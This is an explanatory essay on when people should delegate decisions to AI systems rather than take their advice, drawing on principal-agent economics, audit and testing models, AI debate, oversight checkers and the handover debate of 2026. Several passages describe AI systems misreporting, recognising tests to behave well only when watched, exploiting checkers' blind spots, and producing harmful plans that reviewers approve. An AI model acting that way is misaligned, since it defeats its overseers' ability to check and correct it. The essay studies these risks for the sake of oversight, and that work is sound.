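*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* allows for any mixture of aims. The principal assigns probabilities to what the agent values, to how accurate its beliefs are, and to its reach, meaning the decisions it would have the opportunity to make. Each decision is whether to accept or reject a gamble. Her expected loss from a decision-maker, herself or the agent, is what it loses by accepting bad gambles plus what it misses by rejecting good ones, each weighted by how likely it is to happen. If she and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when:

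- agent's expected loss ≤ her own expected loss

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. The average is 2, so without advice she always opens it. This is a mistake only when the box contains −5, and her expected loss from that mistake is 1.67.

Bob is better informed because he first looks into another box and learns one of the two values that are not in hers. But opening the box is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, with equal probability, and Alice doesn't know which. When it is worth more to him, he opens boxes that she would want closed, and when it is worth less, he leaves shut some that she would want opened. Her expected loss if he decides is 1.75, slightly more than if she decides herself, so she should not delegate. If he shared her values, it would be 1.33 and she should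 delegate. His information reduces her expected loss by 0.33, but his different aims increase it by 0.42.

The criterion compares delegating to Bob with deciding alone, but leaves out asking him for advice. Suppose he tells Alice only whether he would open the box. When he says no, its contents still average 0.25, so she opens it anyway. His recommendation never changes her decision, so she does as well as she would without him. If he told her truthfully which value he had seen, she would earn as much as by delegating to a Bob who shared her values. So the case for delegation can depend on how much of the agent's knowledge reaches the principal.

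The paper also proves that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires nearly perfect alignment. Once the principal learned what the agent believed and valued, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain is as likely as not, and the agent always puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes that it says 60 only when rain is certain and 40 only when rain is impossible. If it shares her values, she never loses by letting it decide whether to take a simple bet on rain, because its choice is better whenever it differs from the one she would make herself. But she would disagree with some of its choices if she learned what it believed. Suppose a bet costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains. At 60 per cent, the agent would refuse the bet, while Alice would take it because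 learning the agent's belief would make her certain of rain.

When an agent has wider reach than the principal, their errors are no longer directly comparable, because they do not face the same gambles. The paper then subtracts the gains from good gambles accepted:

- agent's expected loss − agent's expected gain ≤ her expected loss − her expected gain

In the example for this case, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can reach three boxes and he can reach those three and two better ones. She earns 0.67 per box on average and he earns 1.9. Even if he charged her 1 per box, she would do better to delegate to him. A drawback of this version of the criterion is that it counts missed gains as losses, so it can favour an agent with few opportunities over one that misses some of its many opportunities but earns more.

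An agent's wider reach can also make delegation more dangerous. A purchasing agent that can negotiate with thousands of suppliers may find contracts its principal would never have found, but it may also commit her to obligations nobody would have offered her directly. She then has to judge the agent's aims in situations she has never faced.

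## Verification that gives control back

An official who can find out what the files justify doesn't need to guess at the system's bias. If she learns that the state is 0.6, she signs 0.6, whatever the system recommended. But she can't read several thousand files for every budget, so she has to decide what to check, how often, and whether someone or something else could do the checking for her.

### What a check is worth

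If a full check reveals the state exactly, it reduces the official's loss to zero in the uniform-quadratic example, so its value equals the loss she would otherwise have had. We can express this value in money by assuming that each 0.01 of loss costs the programme £10,000.

| What she would do without the check | Value at b = 0.12 | Value at b = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | £14,400 | £1,600 |
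| Delegate with the best cap | £12,100 | £1,500 |
| Ask a strategic adviser and decide herself | £35,200 | £13,200 |

If a check costs £5,000 and the official is free to delegate, she should check the first system and let the second decide. The check is worth b², where b is the system's bias, so cutting the bias by two-thirds cuts the check's value by eight-ninths. If a rule forbids her to delegate, she would pay £5,000 to check a strategic system with a bias of 0.04, although letting it decide would have cost her only £1,600.

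These figures assume that she knows the bias. If she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it is 0.04 and a 5 per cent chance that it is 0.5, a check is worth £14,000 on average, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of the larger bias. A system that is probably well aligned can therefore warrant as much checking as one with a known, moderate bias.

If a system adds a constant to the state, as the language models in Crawford and Sobel's game did, a single check reveals the bias, and the official or anyone else who uses the same system can subtract it from every later budget. At b = 0.04, twenty officials with one budget each would save £32,000 between them, but none would save enough to pay the £5,000 alone. Hila models a broader problem of this kind as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user benefits from accepting AI output unchecked but the standards they all rely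 on decline. Because individual users have no reason to change, Hila looks to institutional norms for a remedy.

The same logic applies to errors as to bias. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can lower the quality of the work an institution receives, because some workers rationally stop checking. Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to read a command, recognises 80 per cent of the dangerous ones she reads, and spends an hour on repairs for each one she approves. If 20 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, reading saves her an average of 58 seconds of repairs per command, so she reads them all and four dangerous ones get through. A better AI then halves the number of dangerous commands to 10. Reading now saves only 29 seconds per command, less than the time it takes, so she stops and all 10 get through. She spends less time overall, but her employer is exposed to more than twice as many dangerous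 commands.

### Knowing something the adviser does not

Full checks are the extreme case of a principal having her own information. In the lending example, an officer who knew nothing about the applicants got the same loans whether she took advice or delegated. Garfagnini and colleagues also study a principal who has some information, and in that case taking advice and delegating are no longer equivalent.

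Suppose the officer interviews each applicant and forms a signal between 0 and 1 that is as informative as the system's. The two signals are conditionally independent: if we already know whether an applicant would repay, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the other. As before, half the applicants would repay, and the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. The system has a bias of 0.8, so it treats a repaid loan as worth 1.8.

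In equilibrium, the officer refuses every applicant whose interview signal is below 0.375 and approves every applicant whose signal is above 0.875. Between those points, she follows the system's recommendation. She therefore decides half of all applications on her own evidence.

| Who decides | Bank's earnings per application |
|---|---|
| System alone | 0.230 |
| Officer alone, after the interview | 0.250 |
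| Officer and system must both approve | 0.287 |
| Officer, after the interview and a yes-or-no recommendation | 0.297 |
| Officer, if she could see both signals | 0.333 |

If the system decided on loans itself, it would approve applicants with signals above 0.357, but when the officer makes the final decision, it recommends approval above 0.25. Its recommendation changes the outcome only when her interview went neither badly nor extremely well. Those applicants are better than average, so a lower signal is enough for it to recommend approval. The officer loses some information because of the lower threshold, but she still does much better than she would by delegating.

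The principal could also let the system decide only the cases between 0.375 and 0.875, which gives the same result as a yes-or-no recommendation. Advice does better once the system can use more than two grades, because she can weigh a strong recommendation differently from a weak one. Here, a third grade raises earnings only slightly, from 0.297 to 0.300.

Requiring both approvals earns the bank less than advice does, though it looks more cautious. Under this rule, the system's vote matters even for applicants who impressed the officer, so the system votes to approve anyone with a signal above 0.19. The officer does better by committing to use less of her own information. If she agrees in advance to follow the system whenever her signal is between 0.29 and 0.75, the system raises its threshold to 0.34 and the bank earns 0.303. Delegating every case is never her best option, because it would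 ignore what she learned in her most informative interviews.

The officer's information has to come from a source other than the system, such as an interview rather than the system's own summary of the file. It need not be very accurate. Suppose the budget official makes her own rough estimate, with an average squared error of 0.0144, the same as that of a system that always adds 0.12. If her errors are random, averaging the two estimates halves the average squared error to 0.0072.

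Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, builds a policy around this kind of average:

- action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently, and α is the authority the organisation gives the AI. Dixon argues that α should depend on the AI's track record, checked against outside evidence, and hardly at all on the confidence the AI reports. In simulations, adjusting α over time worked best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that favoured the reference did better. These tests used synthetic data and a replay of market history, so they don't show how well an organisation would estimate α in practice.

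An overseer also has to keep her own information good enough to be worth averaging with the AI's advice. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed that organisations occasionally give people tasks an AI could do, so that they keep the experience they need to intervene, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the lending example, this would make sense as long as it cost less than 0.067 per application, which is how much better an informed officer with advice does than the system on its own.

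### Auditing only some requests

If the official can verify the state but has to pay for it each time, she needs a rule for when to verify. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a rule that many organisations already use. The agent chooses freely below a threshold. Above it, he can ask for an audit, after which he gets the action the principal would have chosen. For example, a salesperson may offer discounts up to a limit but needs a supervisor's approval for larger ones.

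Halac and Yared prove that this rule is best if audits are cheap enough and the principal can commit to it. Auditing the high cases corrects those decisions. It also deters overspending in the low cases, because an agent who wants more money can no longer pass a low case off as a high one. Auditing everything is never best, however cheap the audits are, because an agent who always wants more has no reason to lie when he asks for the minimum. The principal can grant that request without an audit.

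With b = 0.12 and audits at £5,000 each, the best rule of this kind is to grant 0.07 without an audit and to audit the budget whenever the state is above 0.14. The official's average loss, including audits, is about £4,500, compared with £5,000 if she audited every budget and £12,100 under the best unaudited cap. This rule leaves the system almost no discretion, because an audit costs much less than the £14,400 it saves.

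At £16,000, an audit costs more than it saves on the budget it corrects. Halac and Yared show that she may still do better by auditing only a middle range of states than by never auditing. For example, she could let the system choose any figure up to 0.28 or from 0.76 to 0.88, and require an audit when the state is between 0.4 and 0.6. Her average loss is then £10,500, including £3,200 for audits.

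The audits are worthwhile because of their effect on the budgets she doesn't audit. When the state is 0.35, the system's preferred budget is 0.47, but it may not choose that without an audit. It chooses 0.28 instead, because 0.76 is further from 0.47. If the whole range were open, it would choose 0.47. An audit can therefore be worth more than b² when the prospect of it changes other decisions.

This rule requires the official to commit to decisions she would regret after an audit. When an audit finds a state of 0.6, she has to grant 0.68, because otherwise the system would have taken 0.76 unaudited. When the system asks for an audit at 0.35, she has to penalise it with a figure that neither of them wants. Halac and Yared find that without this commitment, auditing only a middle range stops working. The threshold rule is then best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

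Even the threshold rule can break down with an AI system, because requesting an audit may take it no effort. Suppose the official always signs the right figure after an audit and cannot penalise unnecessary requests. Her limit for unaudited budgets will be below the highest unaudited state, because she sets it for lower states too. In that highest state, the system gets a larger budget by asking for an audit. Once it does, the same happens in the next highest state, and so on until the system refers every budget to her. A human manager would have to prepare paperwork for each request, which discourages him from asking. An AI system's designer could instead set a quota of referrals, so that using one on a small purchase leaves fewer for large ones.

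### Random audits and what an AI could lose

Instead of auditing the largest requests, the official could audit a random share q of them. Misreporting gains the adviser g if she doesn't look and loses him L if she does. He gains nothing on average by misreporting when:

- q × L ≥ (1 − q) × g, or q ≥ g/(g + L)

If an adviser stands to lose nine times what he could gain by lying, the principal can keep him honest by auditing a tenth of his reports. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which verifying less often saves money, but an agent who expects few checks is tempted to cheat. The paper adds that if longer outputs cost more to verify, a principal may prefer a model whose output costs less to check over one that does better work.

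Making L positive is hard. If the official only corrects a false report, L is zero, because the system gets the same budget as if it had been honest. She would then have to audit every report. A human adviser caught lying can also lose a bonus or a job, but an AI system has neither.

The system could lose influence as a penalty for false reports. Suppose the official signs whatever the system reports unless an audit contradicts it, and ignores the system for a year after catching a false report. At b = 0.12, an undetected exaggeration raises the system's payoff by 0.0144, and a year without influence lowers it by 0.0833. Auditing 15 per cent of reports is enough to deter exaggeration if the system weighs both years equally and its training has led it to plan that far ahead. At b = 0.04, 2 per cent is enough. However, the official would lose £83,300 on average by deciding without information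 for a year. This gives her good reason to forgive the system, and the penalty won't deter a system that expects to be forgiven.

A developer could instead apply the penalty in training. The condition then describes which behaviour earns more reward on average, and the developer can set L as high as it likes without hurting anybody. But the penalty deters only misreports that reviewers recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown. With reviewers like these, even auditing every action would deter misreporting only if L were more than six times g. No penalty can deter a kind of misreport that reviewers never notice, and training could teach the system to prefer that kind.

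A model with fixed weights doesn't respond to audits at all while it is in use. They can still correct mistakes, and Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives how many outputs people must review to reach a target:

- share to review = (target − AI's success rate) / [(1 − AI's success rate) × reviewers' catch rate]

If the AI is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers correct 65 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check, they have to check 85 per cent of its outputs to reach a target of 80 per cent accuracy. With a correction rate below 56 per cent, they would miss the target even if they checked every output.

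Azevedo also warns that successful reviews can hide how often an AI is wrong, a problem he calls masking. Suppose an AI is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70 per cent of its errors. The finished work is then right 90 per cent of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the AI no longer needs reviewers and remove them, and accuracy would fall to 67 per cent. To avoid this, an organisation has to record the AI's output before anyone corrects it. Azevedo's evidence comes mainly from simulations, but the masking problem follows from simple arithmetic.

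### Advisers who want opposite things

An official who can't check the files might ask a second adviser who has also read them. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan extend Crawford and Sobel's model to a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps her if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, a single round can't produce full honesty, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

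A second adviser with the opposite bias is useful because some of its advice goes against that bias. Suppose one system is biased toward a level 0.12 higher than the official prefers, and another toward a level 0.12 lower. If the first recommends 0.6 and the second replies that even 0.6 is too low, the official has good reason to believe the second. If the second replies that 0.6 is too high, she learns less, because its bias favors that answer anyway. If both systems were biased upward, they would have an incentive to exaggerate in the same direction, so the second's agreement would tell her little. Two copies of one model are likely to share a bias in this way.

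*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes creating opposition artificially by training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each wins by persuading the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some hard information.

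*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports a larger set of experiments in which all the judges were language models. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Debate also made them more accurate than they were unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In tasks without that gap, such as mathematics, the results of this second comparison were mixed.

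These results apply fairly well to the budget official, who also can't read the files. But the researchers knew the answers to their questions, and the debaters argued for assigned sides. If two budget systems both overvalue short waiting lists, she won't learn from a debate between 0.7 and 0.8 that the right figure is 0.6. The models in both studies are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better debaters might expose more errors, or they might make false answers harder for people to reject.

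### Testing the adviser instead of the advice

An official who can't verify this year's recommendation could give the system old cases whose right answers she knows. A deceptive system would then try to behave well in tests and badly in real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses how to prevent this when the principal can neither limit the AI's options nor punish it. She gives the AI tests that look like the real task, and the AI doesn't remember which tasks it has already done.

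Suppose she runs n tests and deploys the system only if it passes them all. Because the system can't tell the tasks apart, it has to misbehave with the same probability r in each. It does harm only if it behaves well in every test and then misbehaves in the real task:

- chance of harm = r × (1 − r)ⁿ

With nine tests, the chance that a system passes them all and then misbehaves is at most 3.9 per cent, whatever its objective, because a system that misbehaves more often is also more likely to be caught. Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests the principal can screen out misaligned systems, or discipline those she deploys, as strongly as she likes.

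The tests must resemble real use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. Recent AI models also often infer that they may be in a test.

The table shows the worst case for two kinds of test. The last column assumes that the AI can recognise 96 per cent of the tests and never mistakes a real task for a test.

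| Number of tests | Highest chance of harm if the system cannot recognise tests | If it recognises 96 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.9% | 69% |
| 99 | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| 999 | 0.04% | 0.9% |

Tests that the AI can recognise are worth about a twenty-fifth as much as good ones, but using enough of them still works. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that screening remains effective when the AI has partial clues about whether a task is real.

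If a model suspects a test as often in deployment as it does during testing, its suspicion does not help it tell the two apart, and might make it behave well in deployment. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in both settings to judge the problem. The method is also weaker when an agent keeps notes between tasks, because the agent may work out from them when the testing ended.

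If the system passes such tests, the official has a reason to follow it, but she still can't tell whether its recommendation for this year's budget is wrong.

### A proof that nobody has to trust

A principal can check some advice completely without trusting the adviser. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

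A mathematician can rely on such a proof without reading it. The proof would be just as good if the system that wrote it had been hostile or had guessed most of the steps, because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow. In the economic models' terms, the proof is hard information, or very close to it, so the adviser's bias no longer matters.

People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. A Lean file might state the problem wrongly, or assume an extra axiom that makes the result trivial, and the computer would still accept the proof. But mathematicians can read the definitions and the final statement, which are short compared with the proof and take the same work to check however long the proof is. For the Olympiad problems, people translated the statements into Lean before AlphaProof began.

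The budget official can't get a proof of this kind for 0.7, because nobody can write down in a formal language what a careful reader of the files would conclude. She can get one for parts of her problem. A program can verify that each payment matches a signed contract and that no applicant appears twice, which leaves her less to judge for herself.

A proof about software covers only what the specification states. It can establish that a payment program never pays an invoice twice, but it won't show that the program pays the wrong supplier if the specification doesn't require paying the right one. If an AI wrote both the program and the specification, the program could pass the check and still not do what the user wanted. The user keeps control of the result only if she understands the specification well enough to notice what it leaves out.

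### Who checks the checker

Most automated checkers are AI models that judge whether an action or an answer looks acceptable. Anthropic tested one that missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, while people missed most of them. A user who relies on this checker is better protected than if she approved commands herself, but she has delegated the approvals and now needs a reason to trust the checker.

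Adding checkers helps only if they fail on different cases. Two independent checkers that each miss 11 per cent of dangerous commands would together miss about 1 per cent. If both learned from the same data and overlook the same commands, they would still miss 11 per cent. Azevedo describes how errors spread when several checks depend on one upstream source. In one of his examples, the failure of a shared source lowers the quality of the final output by 29 per cent, despite several checks in between.

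The user can test a checker without repeating its work by planting errors and counting how many it finds. If it catches all of 59 randomly chosen errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind. She needs some errors that she, or someone she trusts for other reasons, can recognise with certainty. The result covers only the kinds of error she planted. An AI that has learned which errors the checker overlooks will make other kinds, and the 59 successes are little evidence that the checker would catch those.

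Lean avoids an endless series of checkers because a small, fixed program decides whether each step is valid. People can read that program, and others can write a second one to compare with it. An AI checker has no such core, so somebody has to keep comparing its verdicts with facts from outside the system. For a coding agent, one such fact might be whether any files are missing the next morning. For the budget official, the facts might come from a random sample of case files that she or her staff read without seeing the recommendation.

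## Whether AI that only advises keeps people in control

Because people can verify only part of what a capable AI recommends, some researchers have proposed building systems that are limited to making recommendations and leave every decision to a person. Critics reply that someone who cannot judge a plan carries it out on trust, so making the final decision gives her little control. This is the choice economists study between taking advice and delegating a decision, applied to AI systems that may know far more than anyone who oversees them.

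### Oracles, tools and scientists

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. People choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people who read them.

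Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this kind of oracle was still an agent, just locked in a box. Karnofsky (2012), in a critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, instead proposed "tool AI", modeled on Google Maps. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action scores highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and look at another.

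Karnofsky accepts that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but sees no reason for it to mislead the user about its results. In the budget example, a tool might recommend 0.7 because someone set it to give too much weight to waiting lists, but it would not raise the figure to 0.8 to offset the 0.1 it expected the official to subtract. A person makes the final decision in order to catch a badly chosen measure, which is easier when the adviser does not change its advice to offset corrections.

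Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part of it generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by giving probabilities based on those theories. People supply the aims. For example, a health minister might ask how likely each of three vaccines is to cause serious side effects, then decide how much risk to accept.

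The same paper suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that would block another system's action if the probability of harm were too high. A person would set the threshold and software would make each decision, which is closer to delegation with a limit on risk than to advice. The threshold also has to allow for the number of actions. If it is 1 per cent and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk, people should expect about nine harmful ones.

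### Plans that people take on trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein is meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted.

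A designer might require the AI to give explanations people can understand, but the AI then has to choose what to tell them. Suppose it has two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Each plan has too many effects to list, so the AI will mention the music only if it knows that people care about it. An accurate explanation can therefore leave out the fact that would have changed the decision.

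Rewarding accurate explanations can also go wrong. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If designers reward good outcomes instead, the AI may tell people something false to get them to do what it rates as good.

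In the discussion below the essay, Karnofsky replied that software developers routinely work with programs whose inner workings nobody could follow. They build an interface that displays the important consequences, run the program, check the results and adjust the program. He said people would carry out the AI's plans by other means, and would automate more only once the plans had proved reliable. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a general intelligence. The winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be considerably harder to explain than those of Google Maps. He did plan to keep parts of an AI understandable, and guessed that this might be 30 per cent of the whole project's difficulty.

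Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a principal's approval adds nothing unless she can recognise some of the bad proposals.

Even that ability protects her less against a system that searches for plans she will approve. Suppose she recognises 90 per cent of harmful plans and approves all the harmless ones. If a tenth of the plans are harmful and the system chooses them without regard to her verdicts, only about 1 per cent of those she approves will be harmful. But suppose the system's objective favours a harmful plan and the system can predict her verdicts. If she has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each harmful draft, the system has a 90 per cent chance of finding one she would approve among 22 such drafts. The system need not intend to deceive her, because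 training that rewards approval would select the same plans. Karnofsky's tool avoids this only if its developers never train it on whether people accept its advice.

### Is judging a plan easier than making one?

The case for advice-only AI depends on people being able to judge plans they could not have made, and that ability varies by task. The examples below come mostly from the exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky.

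| Recommendation | What a person can check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that solve a Rubik's Cube | Whether the cube ends up solved | Whether a shorter solution exists |
| A driving route | How long the journey takes | Whether another route would have been faster |
| A protein to treat cancer | Its shape, by making it in a laboratory | Whether it helps patients, until a trial |
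| A budget of 0.7 | Whether the subtotals add up | Whether the case files justify it |

A solution to a Rubik's Cube can be much harder to find than to check. Yudkowsky recounts that researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Anyone can check one of the program's solutions by turning the cube, so the program's aims don't matter to a user who only wants the cube solved.

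People can do much of the checking of the route and the protein by trying them out, and Karnofsky's procedure also relies on trying out recommendations. This works well when a failure is small and people notice it. A clinical trial, for example, exposes a few hundred patients to a drug before millions take it. But nobody can test a plan this way if its first failure would be irreversible, or if it works as promised for years before the harm appears.

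In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers a high-stakes task, using AI to find out how to make later AI safe. He describes two ways to decide whether to rely on such work. People can evaluate the output, perhaps with AI assistance, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, for example by studying how the system was trained and how it behaves elsewhere, which amounts to trusting the producer.

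Carlsmith expects AI output to be easiest to evaluate when researchers are trying to improve a score, harder in ordinary experimental science, where others can still repeat the work, and hardest in conceptual research. An example of conceptual research is an argument that a safety method will keep working on systems nobody has built yet. Experts disagree about such arguments even when people write them. Carlsmith suggests that automated experimental work could first teach researchers when an AI's good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't.

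The critics are therefore right only about tasks where people can't check the AI's advice. A mathematician with an advice-only system stays in control of which proofs she accepts, because a computer can check them. A government would have much less control over a forty-year economic plan. Ministers couldn't check the plan that way, so they would have to rely on evidence about the adviser, and evidence that justifies following its advice also largely justifies letting it decide.

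### The pressure to let systems act

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that advice-only systems will lose to systems that act (agents), for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they don't wait for a person. They can also become more capable, since a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations learns more than one that works with whatever it is given.

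As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the time a task needs. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which takes an AI one minute and a person ten minutes to approve. The task takes more than 18 hours with approval and 1 hour 40 minutes without it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the task takes 10 minutes without approval but still nearly 17 hours with it. A company could ask people to approve only the overall plan, which would remove most of the delay, but they would no longer see the individual steps.

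Yudkowsky made the related point that programmers of ordinary software leave people out wherever the drawbacks of consulting them outweigh the benefits. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Karnofsky had anticipated the argument from competition. He argued that a programmer who released a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring conventional caution, and would probably ignore any theory of how to build a safe agent too. He thought the remedy was security that stops people from launching such systems. This is a fair reply about a reckless programmer, but a weaker one about many careful users who each remove one approval that seems to add nothing. His own proposal allows people to drop particular steps of human review once experience shows that the steps work as intended.

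Later experience fits Branwen's prediction better. AI companies now sell the same language models both as advisers and as agents, and many Claude Code users let it run some commands without asking them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. However, coding suits agents unusually well because tests catch many mistakes and programmers can often undo the rest.

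### Losing influence without a handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seized power and nobody decided to give it away. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, even if elections and courts continued as before.

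The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI could lobby for rules that favour more automation, which would further reduce workers' bargaining power. Each replacement of people with AI might make sense for the organisation that chose it. An advice-only rule would not prevent this, because officials could keep signing every decision while the institutions around them depended less and less on their knowledge and wishes.

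Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate to AI may keep effective rights to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A loss of influence becomes permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain it. A tax office that uses AI for every assessment might still recover control if it could switch suppliers, had staff who could assess a return themselves, and answered to a parliament that could order the change. All three safeguards can weaken without anyone deciding to give them up. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and nobody has yet measured how far such a process has gone.

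### What the economic models leave out

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that research on principals and agents gives little reason to expect disaster from smarter agents, since people regularly employ lawyers and doctors who know more than they do. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reply that this research provides little evidence either way, because its models rarely include an agent far more intelligent than its principal, or a principal who is unaware of some of the things her agent could do.

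Most of the models concern agency rent, the extra an agent can gain from its position. A manager who inflates a budget collects such a rent, but the owner still has a company and can dismiss the manager. The models also usually assume that courts will enforce the contract, and Carlier and Davidson doubt this would hold for very capable AI. They also warn that the results tend to change with the assumptions, so a finding about one setting may not apply to another.

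The uniform-quadratic example is limited because the official knows that the right budget lies between 0 and 1, and the worst the system can do is choose a bad number in that range. She never faces a proposal with consequences she has not imagined. The example can show why a small difference in aims harms advice more than it harms a delegated decision, which is the core of Dessein's result, but not how likely an AI is to have slightly different aims or what happens if the principal loses the power to end the relationship.

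### Open delegation under conditions

If approval adds little for some decisions, people could openly delegate those decisions within limits. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses American administrative law as a guide. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their original purpose. It must give each agency a guiding principle, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law that gives it power. By analogy, an AI might be allowed to decide matters within its mandate but not how far the mandate extends.

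Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, so they check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons at the time. The public can comment on proposed rules, which brings in facts that the agency lacked. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI proposes the level of risk at which a company must fully evaluate a new model, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

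These procedures would give people more than a right to refuse. Public comment is probably the most valuable part, because the information comes from outsiders who may want a different result. The requirement to give reasons is harder to apply to AI, since a model's written explanation may not describe what produced its decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will help, and calls the whole analysis preliminary.

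Some people would delegate much more to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, summarises an October 2026 essay in which the writer Scott Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists think that people may serve their own interests best by putting aligned AI in control, which Alexander finds plausible. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, or how most of humanity would consent. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate, based on a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism.

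The disagreement became a public dispute between AI companies in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars, which give people good reason to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions less well.

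Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accepts that people may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems.

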